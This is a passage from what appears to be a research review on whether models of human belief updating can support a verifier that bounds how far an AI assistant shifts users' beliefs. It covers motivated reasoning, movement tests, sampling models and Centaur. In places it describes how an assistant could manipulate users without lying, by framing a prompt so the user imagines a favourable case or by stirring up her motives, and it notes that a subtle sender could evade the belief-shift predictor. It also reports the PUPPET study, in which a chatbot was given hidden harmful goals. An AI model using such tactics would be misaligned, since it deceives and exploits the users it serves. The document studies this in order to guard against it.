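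To test whether people reason this way, the researchers had to supply the priors themselves. They showed 417 people a chart of how common four diseases were, two in each of two classes, and then two contradictory test results. In one condition, the tests indicated the most common disease and a rare one from the other class. A Bayesian would dismiss the rare disease and become more certain of the more likely class. Among participants who also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group whose test results named only the classes. Among those who did not have to choose, the most common response was to become less certain. Priors therefore influenced people in the predicted direction, but many did not follow Bayes' rule even when given the figures.

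### Motives that look like priors

Suppose the buyer's wish for the car, which multiplied her odds by 1.6 in the fifth section, raises her odds by that factor before she sees any evidence. When the verifier asks for her prior, she says 35% instead of 25%. After a report with a likelihood ratio of 3, she says 62%. A Bayesian with no such wish who started at 35% would give the same answers, now and after every later report.

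*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021) proves this for a natural class of models. Everyone in these models who reasons from a motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a person without the motive who holds the same beliefs after any signal. Researchers therefore can't detect motives by comparing how people with different politics or priors respond to information. A Bayesian explanation of someone's behaviour, such as the one for Alice and Bob, doesn't rule out a motive either.

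If two models agree about every possible message, a verifier can use either. The equivalence becomes dangerous when a message can change the motive itself. An assistant that describes how much the buyer's friends would admire the car may raise her factor from 1.6 to 3, and so her belief from 62% to 75%, while her Bayesian equivalent would ignore the description and stay at 62%.

Motives that affect how people handle new information are easier to detect. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) tests whether the order of information matters, which it shouldn't for a Bayesian. But if people dismiss unwelcome arguments, their conclusions should depend on whether they already know an argument is unwelcome when they read it. Researchers can test this without knowing anyone's prior or likelihoods by giving two randomly assigned groups the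 same information in different orders.

In the first experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans judged real ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. Participants saw an argument for or against each proposition and learned, either before or after the argument, which politicians supported or opposed it. Endorsements from a participant's own party had more than twice the influence of a favourable argument, but they had no more influence when they came first. In the second experiment, participants who had to argue for a proposition ended up about 7 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for it than those who had to argue against it. The gap was nearly 12 points when participants knew their side before reading the information.

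An order effect shows that people are not simple Bayesians, but a motive is not necessarily responsible, because someone who neglects base rates also gives more weight to whatever she heard last. The absence of an order effect does not show that people are Bayesian, since a buyer who takes the square root of every likelihood ratio reaches the same belief in any order. Little and Nunnari concede that no design is likely to detect a motive that affects only the prior.

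### A model that fits everything

Errors in updating can also look like correct updating from wrong assumptions. Aislinn Bohren and Daniel Hauser showed in 2023, according to Kobayashi, that many non-Bayesian rules produce the same beliefs as Bayes' rule with a misspecified likelihood. For example, a buyer with β = 0.5 treats a report with a likelihood ratio of 3 as if the ratio were √3, or about 1.7. A Bayesian who wrongly believes that 52% of faulty cars, rather than 30%, get a clean report would update by the same amount.

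Defenders of the Bayesian model can use this freedom to explain awkward findings. In *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, Haydar (2025) argues that behaviour the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum considers deeply un-Bayesian does not undermine Bayesian accounts. *Rational Irrationality* reports that Bayesian models can reproduce polarisation over climate change, and that fitting them to experimental data can help identify its causes. Such explanations may be correct, but a verifier can't rely on a model whose priors and likelihoods researchers set only after seeing how people responded.

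A modeller can describe any change in belief that stops short of certainty as Bayesian by choosing a suitable likelihood ratio. If the buyer jumps from 25% to 97% because the assistant says hello, the modeller can suppose that she thinks assistants greet buyers of sound cars 97 times as often as buyers of faulty ones. A model that allows this ratio cannot rule out that a greeting would persuade her to buy a faulty car. For the model to support a guarantee, researchers must fix the likelihoods in advance, for example by estimating them from one set of messages and then using them to predict reactions to another.

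### How much should a belief move?

Some tests of Bayesian updating don't require anyone to know what a person thinks each message means. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, base one on the idea that a Bayesian who keeps changing her mind should, on average, also be getting more certain. They define two quantities for a belief that moves from p to p′:

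- **Movement** is the squared change, (p′ − p)².
- **Uncertainty** is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

Movement minus the reduction in uncertainty simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − p′). A correctly informed Bayesian expects her next belief to equal her current one on average, so the expected value of this expression is zero. Over any period, her expected total movement therefore equals the expected reduction in her uncertainty. If she starts at 50% and eventually learns the truth, her uncertainty falls from 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to zero, so her total movement must average 0.25, whatever evidence she sees on the way.

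Suppose the buyer starts at 50%, and an inspection takes her to 75% or 25%, a movement of 0.0625. She then learns the truth, which agrees with the inspection three times out of four. She moves another 25 points if it agrees, adding 0.0625, and 75 points if it doesn't, adding 0.5625. This step adds 0.1875 on average, bringing the average total to 0.25.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three kinds of data in the 2019 version of their paper:

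| Source of the beliefs | Result |
|---|---|
| Over 3,000 forecasters predicting nearly 300 geopolitical events | 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty |
| An algorithm predicting baseball games during play | Slightly too little movement |
| Prices in Betfair's sports betting markets | Nearly equal, after removing rapid changes that looked like trading noise |

Forecasters who revised their forecasts too much on one event tended to do so on others, so the excess movement seems to be a stable trait. In the study's model, base-rate neglect and overreaction to evidence both cause excess movement, while conservatism causes too little. A person who neglects base rates and is also conservative could therefore pass the test if the two errors cancelled out.

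The test examines many changes of belief because the equality holds only on average. Even a perfect Bayesian sometimes sees misleading evidence and reverses course. For someone who starts at 50% and ends in certainty, Augenblick and Rabin prove that total movement exceeds 2.07 at most 5% of the time, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is about 1.31. Even 1.31 would take 33 swings of 20 points each, far more than most conversations contain. Very little movement in a single case doesn't show that someone departs from Bayesian updating. If a politician has a 50% chance of getting through a long campaign without a gaffe, a Bayesian who watches him succeed grows slightly more confident each day, and her total movement is close to zero.

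The test also can't detect an error in a single update from 50%, since 2p − 1 is then zero. Suppose an assistant takes every undecided buyer from 50% to 75%, whether or not the car is sound. Movement and the reduction in uncertainty are both 0.0625, so the buyers pass the test, although their average belief has risen by 25 points. If half the cars are faulty, the test detects the error only once the buyers learn the truth, when their total movement averages 0.375 and the total reduction in uncertainty is 0.25. It therefore can't detect this error on questions that nobody ever settles.

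Failing the test doesn't show which part of the model is wrong either. Augenblick and Rabin assume that the person's prior matches the real frequencies and that she understands how her evidence arises. So the naive chatbot user from the second section can fail the test even though she applies Bayes' rule perfectly. This is partly useful to a verifier, because the limits in that section don't protect this user anyway.

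### Asking people for probabilities

All these methods depend on people reporting their beliefs accurately. Experimenters can reward accuracy with a *scoring rule*, which pays according to how close a stated probability was to the outcome. A common version pays $1 minus the squared error, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. A participant who believes the probability is b but reports r can expect to earn (r − b)² dollars less than if she had reported b, so she does best by answering honestly. But if she believes 25% and reports 35%, her expected loss is only one cent, which gives her little incentive to think harder about her answer.

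A scoring rule also requires an outcome the experimenter can check. Little and Nunnari could not check whether participants would vote for a proposition in another state, so they paid for accurate predictions of how other people would answer. Being assigned to argue for a proposition raised these predictions too, but by less than it raised participants' own support.

Random errors in people's answers look like changes of mind. If answers have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the errors add an average of 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 of false movement to each change between answers. Over ten changes, that adds 0.05, which is 20% of the 0.25 expected from someone who starts at 50%. Errors of 1 point would add less than 1% of that expected movement. Augenblick and Rabin likewise conclude that small errors and rounding hardly matter but that very large errors inflate the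 result. They suggest that it may be better to treat such large errors as departures from Bayes' rule than as a nuisance to remove.

Rounding is a bigger problem for measuring likelihood ratios. If the buyer rounds to the nearest 5% and says 25% before the report and 50% after it, her ratio could be anything from 2.4 to 3.8. The problem is worse near certainty. Someone who says 99%, rounded to the nearest whole percent, may have odds anywhere between 66:1 and 199:1.

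Asking about a belief can also change it. A user may never have wondered how often faulty cars get clean inspection reports until an experimenter asks her. She may then discount the report, so researchers would underestimate how easily an ordinary user is misled. Jern and colleagues found that asking which test was more likely to be accurate moved participants slightly towards the Bayesian answer, though not significantly. Researchers can check for such effects by asking only a random half of participants about their priors and likelihoods and comparing the two halves' final beliefs.

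An experimenter can avoid asking about likelihoods by stating how reliable each message is. *Bayesian or biased?* reports two studies that gave Americans noisy but informative signals about political questions, so the researchers could compare participants' final beliefs with a Bayesian benchmark. Little and Nunnari object that people rarely receive political information in this form. An assistant's ordinary sentences don't come with a stated accuracy either, so users may interpret them quite differently.

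### A set of priors instead of one

If nobody can measure a user's prior exactly, a verifier could require its conclusions to hold for every prior in a set, which statisticians call *robust Bayesian analysis*. *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism* endorses the view that robust Bayesian analysis is the only satisfactory method for those who accept the likelihood principle, which roughly means that data matter only through their likelihoods. A set of priors resembles the nondeterministic human models in the first section, except that every possible user still follows Bayes' rule.

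Uncertainty about the prior for the claim itself doesn't weaken the guarantee much. The second section's limit on false certainty rises with a user's prior odds, so it only has to be calculated for the highest prior in the set. For users with correct likelihoods, the limit is about 1% if they start at 50% on a false claim, 4% if they start at 80%, and 9% if they start at 90%.

Uncertainty about background beliefs weakens guarantees more. Suppose a verifier knows that everyone shares Alice and Bob's view of how studies work, but has no idea what they think most experts believe. A pair of contradictory studies can then multiply or divide a reader's odds by at most 0.25/0.09, or about 2.8. This limit holds for every possible belief about the experts, so a proof can use it. But the verifier must allow for a balanced summary of two studies taking an undecided reader to 74% or 26%. After three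 such pairs, she could be at 96%. The verifier therefore couldn't guarantee that balanced evidence leaves undecided people undecided, even though most readers might hardly move.

Researchers who use a set of priors still need to know the likelihoods. Suppose the correct likelihood ratio for each of an assistant's reports is 3, but rounding could raise a user's own ratio to 3.8, about 1.27 times the correct value. If she can make this error with every report, the 1/99 limit on false certainty rises to about 11% after ten reports and exceeds 100% after 20. More data might not settle what the likelihoods are if the researchers are unsure of their own model. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026), a paper on statistical estimation, shows that researchers who disagree about how their model may be wrong can draw different conclusions from the same data.

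Developers could instead try to measure an upper bound on shifts in people's odds, like the one in the first section. If they test a message on 300 randomly chosen users and none multiplies her odds by more than 4, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of users would. A guarantee based on this bound would therefore leave out up to 1% of users and would not cover new messages the system writes after the test.

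## Do approximately Bayesian models describe people better?

Many of the errors described in earlier sections may arise because people lack the time and memory to apply Bayes' rule exactly. If a car could have any combination of 20 faults, exact updating requires a buyer to weigh the evidence under all 2^20 combinations, just over a million. Some psychologists therefore model people as Bayesians who approximate the right answer with limited time and memory. If this is correct, a verifier might keep the Bayesian observer model and add a margin for the approximation error.

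### The best use of limited means

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) sets out a general method for building such models. The modeller asks which procedure would give a person the best results after deducting for the time and computation it requires, and predicts that the person uses something close to it. A model built this way is called *resource-rational*.

Suppose a person estimates a probability by imagining cases and counting how often the event happens. If the true probability is 50%, her expected squared error after N independent cases is 0.25/N. If the effort of imagining each case is as bad for her as 0.01 of squared error, she should minimise 0.25/N + 0.01N. The total is lowest at five cases, where it is 0.10, compared with 0.26 for one case and 0.21 for twenty. Her estimate will typically be off by 22 percentage points, but imagining more cases would not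 be worth the effort. If accuracy became four times as important, she should imagine ten cases.

Some behaviour fits this account. When one of two responses is correct 70% of the time, people often choose it on about 70% of trials, although they would do better to choose it every time. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) point out in *The Bayesian Sampler* that someone who imagined one case per trial and followed it would produce this pattern. People also choose the better response more often when the rewards are higher, as they would if higher rewards led them to imagine more cases.

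### Correcting for a small sample

Counting imagined cases can give extreme estimates when there are few of them. Someone who remembers throwing at a coconut once and hitting it would conclude that she always hits. Zhu and colleagues propose that people correct for this with a prior over the probability. The prior is symmetric with strength b, and it works like adding b successes and b failures to the count. With b = 1, one hit in one throw gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67%, instead of 100%.

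If the event's probability under the person's internal model is p, her average report after N samples is

(pN + b) / (N + 2b)

With five samples and b = 1, a probability of 90% becomes 79% on average, and one of 10% becomes 21%. This correction makes people conservative but also more accurate. If all probabilities are equally common, it reduces the average squared error from 0.033 to 0.024. A weaker correction may be more realistic. Zhu and colleagues estimated b from how often English texts use phrases such as "likely" and "doubtful", and got 0.27, which turns 90% into 86%.

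The correction also makes people's judgments inconsistent with one another. Suppose a car has a 10% chance of each of three faults and can have at most one of them. With five samples and b = 1, a buyer judges each fault to be 21% likely, but the chance of any of the three to be 36%. If she pays what she expects to get back, an insurer can sell her three separate $100 policies for $64 in total, but she would pay $36 for a single $100 policy that covers all three. The fair price is $30 for either the three policies together or the single one. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such judgments are "vulnerable to exploitation by adversarial agents".

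An experimenter who fitted Grether's rule to reports of 21% and 79% would get exponents of about 0.6 on both the prior and the likelihood, and would conclude that this person neglects base rates and is conservative. In the model, however, her underlying belief is correct and only her report is distorted. This is good news for a verifier, because a distortion that affects only the report does not build up from one update to the next. In the fourth section, by contrast, a buyer whose distorted belief became her next prior was certain to buy a faulty car eventually.

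### Hypotheses that come to mind one at a time

The Bayesian sampler assumes that each imagined case is independent of the last. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, drop this assumption. They start from the observation that people come close to Bayes' rule when an experimenter lists the hypotheses for them, but make systematic errors when they have to think of the hypotheses themselves. Their model uses *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a method that statisticians developed for distributions too complicated to calculate directly. In its simplest form, a person searches as follows:

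1. She starts with one hypothesis, usually whatever the question brings to mind.
2. She thinks of another hypothesis that resembles it.
3. If the new one is more probable, she moves to it. If it is less probable, she moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, so she moves to a hypothesis one third as probable a third of the time.
4. She repeats this for as long as she has time. Her judged probability for each hypothesis is the share of steps she spent on it.

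She compares only two hypotheses at a time, so she never has to add up all million combinations. With unlimited steps, the shares match the exact Bayesian posterior, but after a few steps they still depend heavily on where she started.

The car buyer from the first section thinks a car has a 25% chance of being sound. Suppose she takes five steps, counting the start, and considers the opposite possibility 30% of the time. Without receiving any evidence, she judges the chance to be 60% on average if she starts by imagining a sound car, and 13% if she starts by imagining a faulty one.

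This explains *unpacking effects*, in which listing examples of an event changes its judged probability. People give different answers when asked how likely someone is to die of natural causes and how likely they are to die of "a heart attack, cancer or another natural cause", although the two events are the same. Typical examples raise the judged probability and unusual ones lower it. In Dasgupta and colleagues' model, this happens because the examples determine where people start their search for possibilities. Suppose a photograph shows a table, and the question is whether it also shows something beginning with C. Someone who has just read "chair or curtain" starts with objects often found near tables, whereas someone who has just read "cow or cannon" starts with objects rarely found there and may run out of time before thinking of likelier ones.

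Dasgupta and colleagues tested this with questions about the objects in a scene, and produced both effects in the same task by changing only which examples they named. Their model also predicts that people who can take fewer steps depend more on where they start. Two further experiments, on time pressure and on mental load, only partly confirmed this, which leaves some doubt about whether limited resources cause the effect. Participants may also have treated the examples as information, since a questioner who names only cows and cannons presumably has no better candidates.

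### Which models fit best?

The *probability theory plus noise* model of Costello and Watts is the closest rival to the Bayesian sampler, and it needs no prior. In this model, people count remembered cases but misread each one with probability d. Their average report is (1 − 2d)p + d, which is the same as the Bayesian sampler's formula if d = b/(N + 2b). For example, a person with five samples and b = 1 gives the same average answers as someone who misreads each memory with probability 1/7.

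The models differ on conditional questions, such as how likely a day is to be icy if it is frosty. Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students 40 questions about English weather, three times each. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero under the laws of probability and average zero under the noise model. For strongly related events, seven of the eight sums differed from zero in the direction the Bayesian sampler predicts. The Bayesian sampler best fit the average answers of 40 students, the noise model those of 18, and plain counting those of one. In a second experiment, with 84 students and more loosely related events, the Bayesian sampler was the best fit for 62% of the students.

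When Zhu and colleagues compared the full spread of each student's answers instead of the averages, the better-fitting model depended on how many samples they allowed. The Bayesian sampler fitted better with at most 17 samples. In the second experiment, the noise model fitted significantly more students once the limit was 24 or higher. They also note that slightly changing how the noise model treats conditional questions would give it the same average predictions as the Bayesian sampler.

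This uncertainty matters to a verifier. With five samples and b = 1, the Bayesian sampler never reports more than 6/7, or 86%, so a verifier might conclude that such a user will never take an action that requires 90% confidence. But the user may instead be misreading a seventh of her memories. When the true probability is 90%, her average report would then be 79%, the same as the Bayesian sampler's, yet she would report 100% about three times in ten.

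Other rivals do worse on some tests. One heuristic model assumes that people judge the probability of "A and B" by averaging their judgments of A and B. It predicts that people will rate "A and B" as more likely than the less likely of the two events at least as often as chance would produce, but for some pairs of events they do so less often. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* treats models based on the mathematics of quantum theory as the main alternative to Bayesian ones. These models produce order effects naturally, but according to Zhu and colleagues, they match some of the sums less well than the noise model does.

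*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) also shows that people differ. It reanalysed an experiment on belief updating and found two types of participant. One type weighted the prior and the evidence correctly but made random errors, and the other was conservative. The conservative participants were more likely to choose correctly because they made fewer random errors. Participants' decisions were on average 96% efficient, where 100% means choosing as well as possible. This is a very good fit for forecasting, but a sender could pick the problems on which people do worst.

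*Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies* reports two experiments that examined samples directly by asking people to name possible outcomes before making risky choices. People named rare outcomes too often and common ones too rarely, though not in their first responses, and successive outcomes tended to have similar values. This similarity supports models in which each sample depends on the last. The excess of rare outcomes is harder to reconcile with the assumption that people sample events in proportion to how likely they believe them to be.

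### Anchors, order and base rates

*Anchoring* is the influence of an initial value, even an irrelevant one, on a later estimate. Sampling models attribute it to the point where sampling starts, and *The samplr package* (Castillo, Li and Sanborn, 2026) reviews evidence for this. In one task it covers, participants moved a bucket to catch bags dropped by a hidden helicopter. Children and older adults were more likely to leave the bucket where it was or to be drawn towards irrelevant cues. A model in which they take fewer samples at a time reproduces both tendencies.

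Spicer and colleagues found that an initial comparison value pulls people's estimates towards it when it is far from the truth, but pushes them away when it is close. The model in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) produces both patterns. In it, a person asked whether a screen shows more than 25 dots starts sampling at 25, stops only when the samples on one side sufficiently outnumber those on the other, and reports her last sample as her estimate. If the true number is near 25, her last sample is therefore likely to be some way from 25. If it is 60, nearly every sample supports "more", so she stops before her samples reach 60.

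The explanations of the various errors use different parts of the theory:

| Error | What produces it in sampling models |
|---|---|
| Conservatism | The correction for a small number of samples |
| Rating "A and B" above A | Fewer samples for the more complicated question |
| Anchoring and unpacking effects | The starting point |
| Order effects | The starting point and the reuse of earlier samples |
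| Base-rate neglect | The correction, or the reuse of earlier inferences |

The correction cannot explain why some people neglect the prior more than the evidence, because it distorts both equally. Dasgupta (2019), in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, argues that people save effort by reusing past inferences, which leads to errors when a new question differs from the usual ones. For example, a doctor whose tests nearly always settle the diagnosis may learn to ignore how common diseases are, and then misjudge a patient whose test provides only weak evidence.

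### Can a model this flexible be wrong?

Bowers and Davis argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) that researchers can adjust priors, likelihoods and utilities until a Bayesian model fits almost any result. They considered such models unfalsifiable and said the models rarely predict data better than the alternatives.

Griffiths, Chater, Norris and Pouget replied that this misrepresents the field. Bowers and Davis (2012) summarise the reply in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* as saying that few researchers claim people are close to optimal or that the brain actually carries out Bayesian calculations. On this view, the models are tools for explaining why people behave as they do, by showing what problem the behaviour solves. Griffiths and his colleagues also complained that the critics had generalised from selected examples and ignored the Bayesian approach's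 advantages over other frameworks.

I find this a reasonable defence of Bayesian models as science, but it gives up the predictions a verifier needs. A model can explain why behaviour makes sense without predicting how a user will respond to an untested sentence.

Sampling models describe a mechanism, which makes them easier to test. In the weather experiment, the predicted sign of the sums depended only on how likely the events were, so Zhu and colleagues could not have reversed it by choosing a different b or N. But the theory as a whole has become more flexible, because resource-rational models need a cost of thinking, and a researcher who can choose that cost can justify any amount of thought. In the example above, five cases are optimal at a cost of 0.01 per case, and two at a cost of 0.0625.

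The choice of algorithm adds more freedom. In the work that Castillo and colleagues review, the helicopter model uses the simple search described above. An algorithm that runs several searches that swap places best reproduces how people's errors fluctuate when they repeatedly judge the length of a sound. A third algorithm, which adds momentum, best describes people who try to name heights at random. The algorithms are also hard to tell apart. When Castillo and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of six algorithms produced a simulated sequence of heights, it was wrong 28% of the time. A verifier would have to cover every algorithm consistent with the data.

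### Who chooses the starting point?

Sampling theory gives error bounds. If a person draws N independent samples, the chance that the share in favour of a claim exceeds its true probability by t or more is at most e^(−2Nt²). The car buyer believes that a car has a 25% chance of being sound and buys if her estimate is above 60%. With five samples, she buys only if at least four show a sound car, which is a share of at least 80%, or 55 points above 25%. The chance of this is at most 5% according to the bound, and the exact figure is 1.6%. The correction for small samples makes no difference, since with b = 1 it turns four out of five into 71%, which is still above 60%.

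Independent samples have no starting point. When each sample depends on the last, a bound must either assume that the start reflects the person's own beliefs or allow for the error it causes. In the earlier example, where the buyer considers the opposite possibility 30% of the time, a start at "sound" raises her average estimate by at most 1.9/N. She would need 38 samples to bring this below 5 points. If she takes only five, her chance of buying depends mainly on the start:

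- If she starts at "sound" one time in four, as her beliefs warrant, she buys 12% of the time.
- If she always starts at "faulty", she buys 3% of the time.
- If an assistant first says, "Imagine driving this car in five years' time", and she pictures a sound car, she buys 39% of the time.

The assistant has said nothing false and given no evidence. If she declines, it can ask her to imagine something else about owning the car. If she starts a new search each time, she has a 77% chance of buying within three attempts. The bound shrinks as the number of samples grows, but a sender who keeps restarting the search prevents her from taking many samples in a row. Remembering her earlier samples would not correct the error, because every search began in the same place. Her pooled estimate would settle near 60% instead of 25%.

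A verifier could assume the worst possible starting point, but it would then need to know how easily users move between hypotheses. If the buyer considers the opposite possibility only 3% of the time, five samples that start at "sound" give an average estimate of 94%. The theoretical limit on the error is then 375 percentage points, which excludes nothing because the error can't exceed 100. This problem is probably common in conversation, where a user may believe one story about a car, an illness or an investment and rarely think of a very different one.

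Requiring the assistant to mention both possibilities would help, and a program could check the text for this, but the question still wouldn't be neutral. If the buyer is equally likely to start at "sound" or "faulty", her average estimate is 37%, because half of her searches begin with a possibility she gives only a 25% chance. With more than two hypotheses, the assistant also decides which ones to mention, and therefore which ones her search never reaches.

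## Can a model trained on human data replace the Bayesian one?

The models in the earlier sections all start from a theory of how people reason. A developer could instead train a neural network on records of how people responded to messages, and have a verifier check an assistant against the network's predictions. The network would be a level 1 world model in the ranking from the first section. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) explains why this approach appeals to engineers, who need accurate predictions that carry over to new situations and may not care which mental processes produce the behaviour.

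Learned models now predict choices in many laboratory experiments better than cognitive models do. They are much worse at predicting how far a conversation will change someone's beliefs. Even high average accuracy would not limit how much a sender could exploit the models' errors.

### From gambles to Centaur

Researchers first tried this approach on choices between gambles, such as an even chance of winning or losing $100 against a certain $0. The main obstacle was a lack of data. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2015 competition to predict what share of people would choose each gamble, which had only 90 problems. A neural network trained only on these data had a typical error of 27 percentage points, compared with 10 for BEAST, a psychological theory that adds several known biases to each gamble's average payoff.

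Bourgin and colleagues combined the two. They used BEAST to predict choices in about 100,000 invented problems, trained a network to reproduce those predictions, and then adjusted it on the real data. The error fell to 7.3 points. They call this method a *cognitive model prior*, because the theory gives the network a starting point that the real data can correct.

They then collected 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems. With 1% of the training data, the theory reduced the network's error from about 20 points to 13. With all the training data, the error was 9.7 points with or without the theory, so enough data had made the theory almost unnecessary. But about a dozen numbers fully describe each of these problems, which isn't true of everything an assistant might say. In 2021, Peterson and colleagues used choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles to search for the best mathematical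 form of the classic theories, and compared the resulting models with unconstrained networks.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, extended the method to any experiment one can describe in words. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices, and trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had seen and done so far. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

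The table shows the typical probability each model gave to the choice a person made, converted from the logarithmic scores that Binz and colleagues report.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without this training | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Task with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
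| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers had built a cognitive model. Some of these comparisons were easy to win. In the task with three options, the cognitive model used parameters from a different experiment and did barely better than the 33% expected from random guessing. The researchers also gave each cognitive model one set of parameters for all participants, although psychologists usually fit such models to each person.

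### Does Centaur capture cognition or patterns in the answers?

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating the person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) illustrates this with a task in which one option pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two rates swap. A model that always predicts the person's previous choice will be right on most trials, because people mostly repeat a choice that pays. But if the model runs on its own previous choices instead of a person's, it never switches options.

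When Centaur ran alone on this task, it adapted only weakly to the switch, and in some runs not at all. The data for this test came from a simple learning model instead of people, so the evidence is not conclusive. In a second task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, and Centaur did not reproduce this difference. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur behaved much like people on the same task, but they compared total rewards and a measure of exploration. Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed from trial to trial. On a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, a specialised model did better than Centaur at both prediction and simulation.

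A verifier that approves an assistant before release has to simulate how users will respond during conversations, because those conversations haven't happened yet.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions it reads. On four tasks, they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". Centaur should have predicted "J" every time, but it still predicted the human choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the record of earlier choices, Centaur still did better than the cognitive models on two of the tasks. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers.

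The false instructions are weaker evidence than they seem, because a good forecaster who saw that a participant had been ignoring the order to answer "J" would also stop expecting her to obey it. Centaur's accuracy also fell in every altered condition, so it uses some of the context. The version with only earlier choices is more worrying for a verifier. A predictor of belief change could similarly be accurate on most messages by learning that people who say 70% before a message usually say something close to 70% afterwards, without learning anything about what makes a message persuasive.

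Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition at all. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a system that thinks and one that doesn't can give the same answers, so matching answers can't show human-like thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that a model like Centaur could fit almost any data with statistical regularities, including data that no human produced. This second objection is about what the same method could learn from other data, so a the result Binz and colleagues report from one game doesn't answer it. Centaur predicted human strategies 64% of the time and an artificial agent's only 35% of the time, and human participants also tended to predict humans better than the agent.

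*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that nothing in Centaur imposes basic human limits, so simple changes to an experiment, or absurd instructions, lead to wildly implausible behaviour. A team including Jeffrey Bowers, whose criticism of Bayesian models appeared in the previous section, found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

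Namazova and colleagues point out that a simulator can be useful without explaining anything. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures without modelling how proteins fold. A verifier that accepts this argument has only the test results to rely on, and Centaur's results provide little evidence about persuasion. Its training data mostly cover learning and decision-making, and Binz and colleagues list social psychology among the subjects they still want to add.

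### Predicting changes of belief

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) reports data on belief change itself. In its study, PUPPET, 1,035 participants from the United States and Britain each chose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and filled in a questionnaire about their background and personality. They then rated how much they agreed with a related statement, from 0 to 100. For the investment question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. After 5 to 10 rounds of messages with GPT-4o, they rated the statement again.

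Participants did not know that the chatbot might have a hidden goal until the researchers told them all at the end. The researchers randomly gave the chatbot a harmful goal that served the system's owner, a goal meant to benefit the user, or no hidden goal. The harmful goals included selling products, extracting personal data and making users dependent on the chatbot. In half of the six conditions, the chatbot could use the participant's profile.

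Shen and colleagues first tested whether methods for detecting manipulative or deceptive language could estimate how much people's beliefs had shifted. GPT-4o scored every conversation on nine measures from earlier work. Eight of them had no significant correlation with the size of the shift, with coefficients from −0.05 to 0.04. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, with a correlation of 0.14. In the Google DeepMind experiments described in the third section, manipulative cues were also poor predictors of belief change.

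The researchers then gave four language models each transcript and the participant's first rating, and asked them to predict the second.

| Model | Correlation with actual shift | Typical error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 points | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 21.9 points | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 points | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 points | −0.1 |

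The last column shows that GPT-4o's predicted ratings were slightly too low on average, while Llama's and Gemini's were too high. An average error near zero, like DeepSeek's, doesn't mean that a model judged the size of the shifts correctly, because upward and downward errors cancel.

The correlations are well above chance, but the predictions were imprecise. The actual shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average shift for every participant would give a typical error of about 22 points. GPT-4o reduced this error by only a tenth, and Llama hardly reduced it at all. Adding participants' profiles made little consistent difference.

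The test was also easier than a verifier's task, because the transcripts included the participants' own replies. A participant who writes "I hadn't thought of that" has revealed something about her second rating. But all four models are old by current standards and none was trained for this task, so a better predictor is surely possible.

GPT-4o's correlation was highest, at 0.54, when the chatbot had a harmful goal and used the participant's profile. All four models did worst when the chatbot used the profile for a benign goal, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that overt strategies are easier to read. This explanation is tentative because each condition had only about 170 people, but if it is right, a sender could evade the predictor by being subtle.

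### Agreement with an equation

Another way to simulate a person is to train a language model to follow one of the rules from earlier sections. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, using trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose published records run from 1674 to 1913. They split each trial into pieces of evidence and used a language model to rate how strongly each piece pointed to guilt, and crowdworkers largely agreed with the ratings. Other models then played the court, saw the evidence in stages, and judged the defendant.

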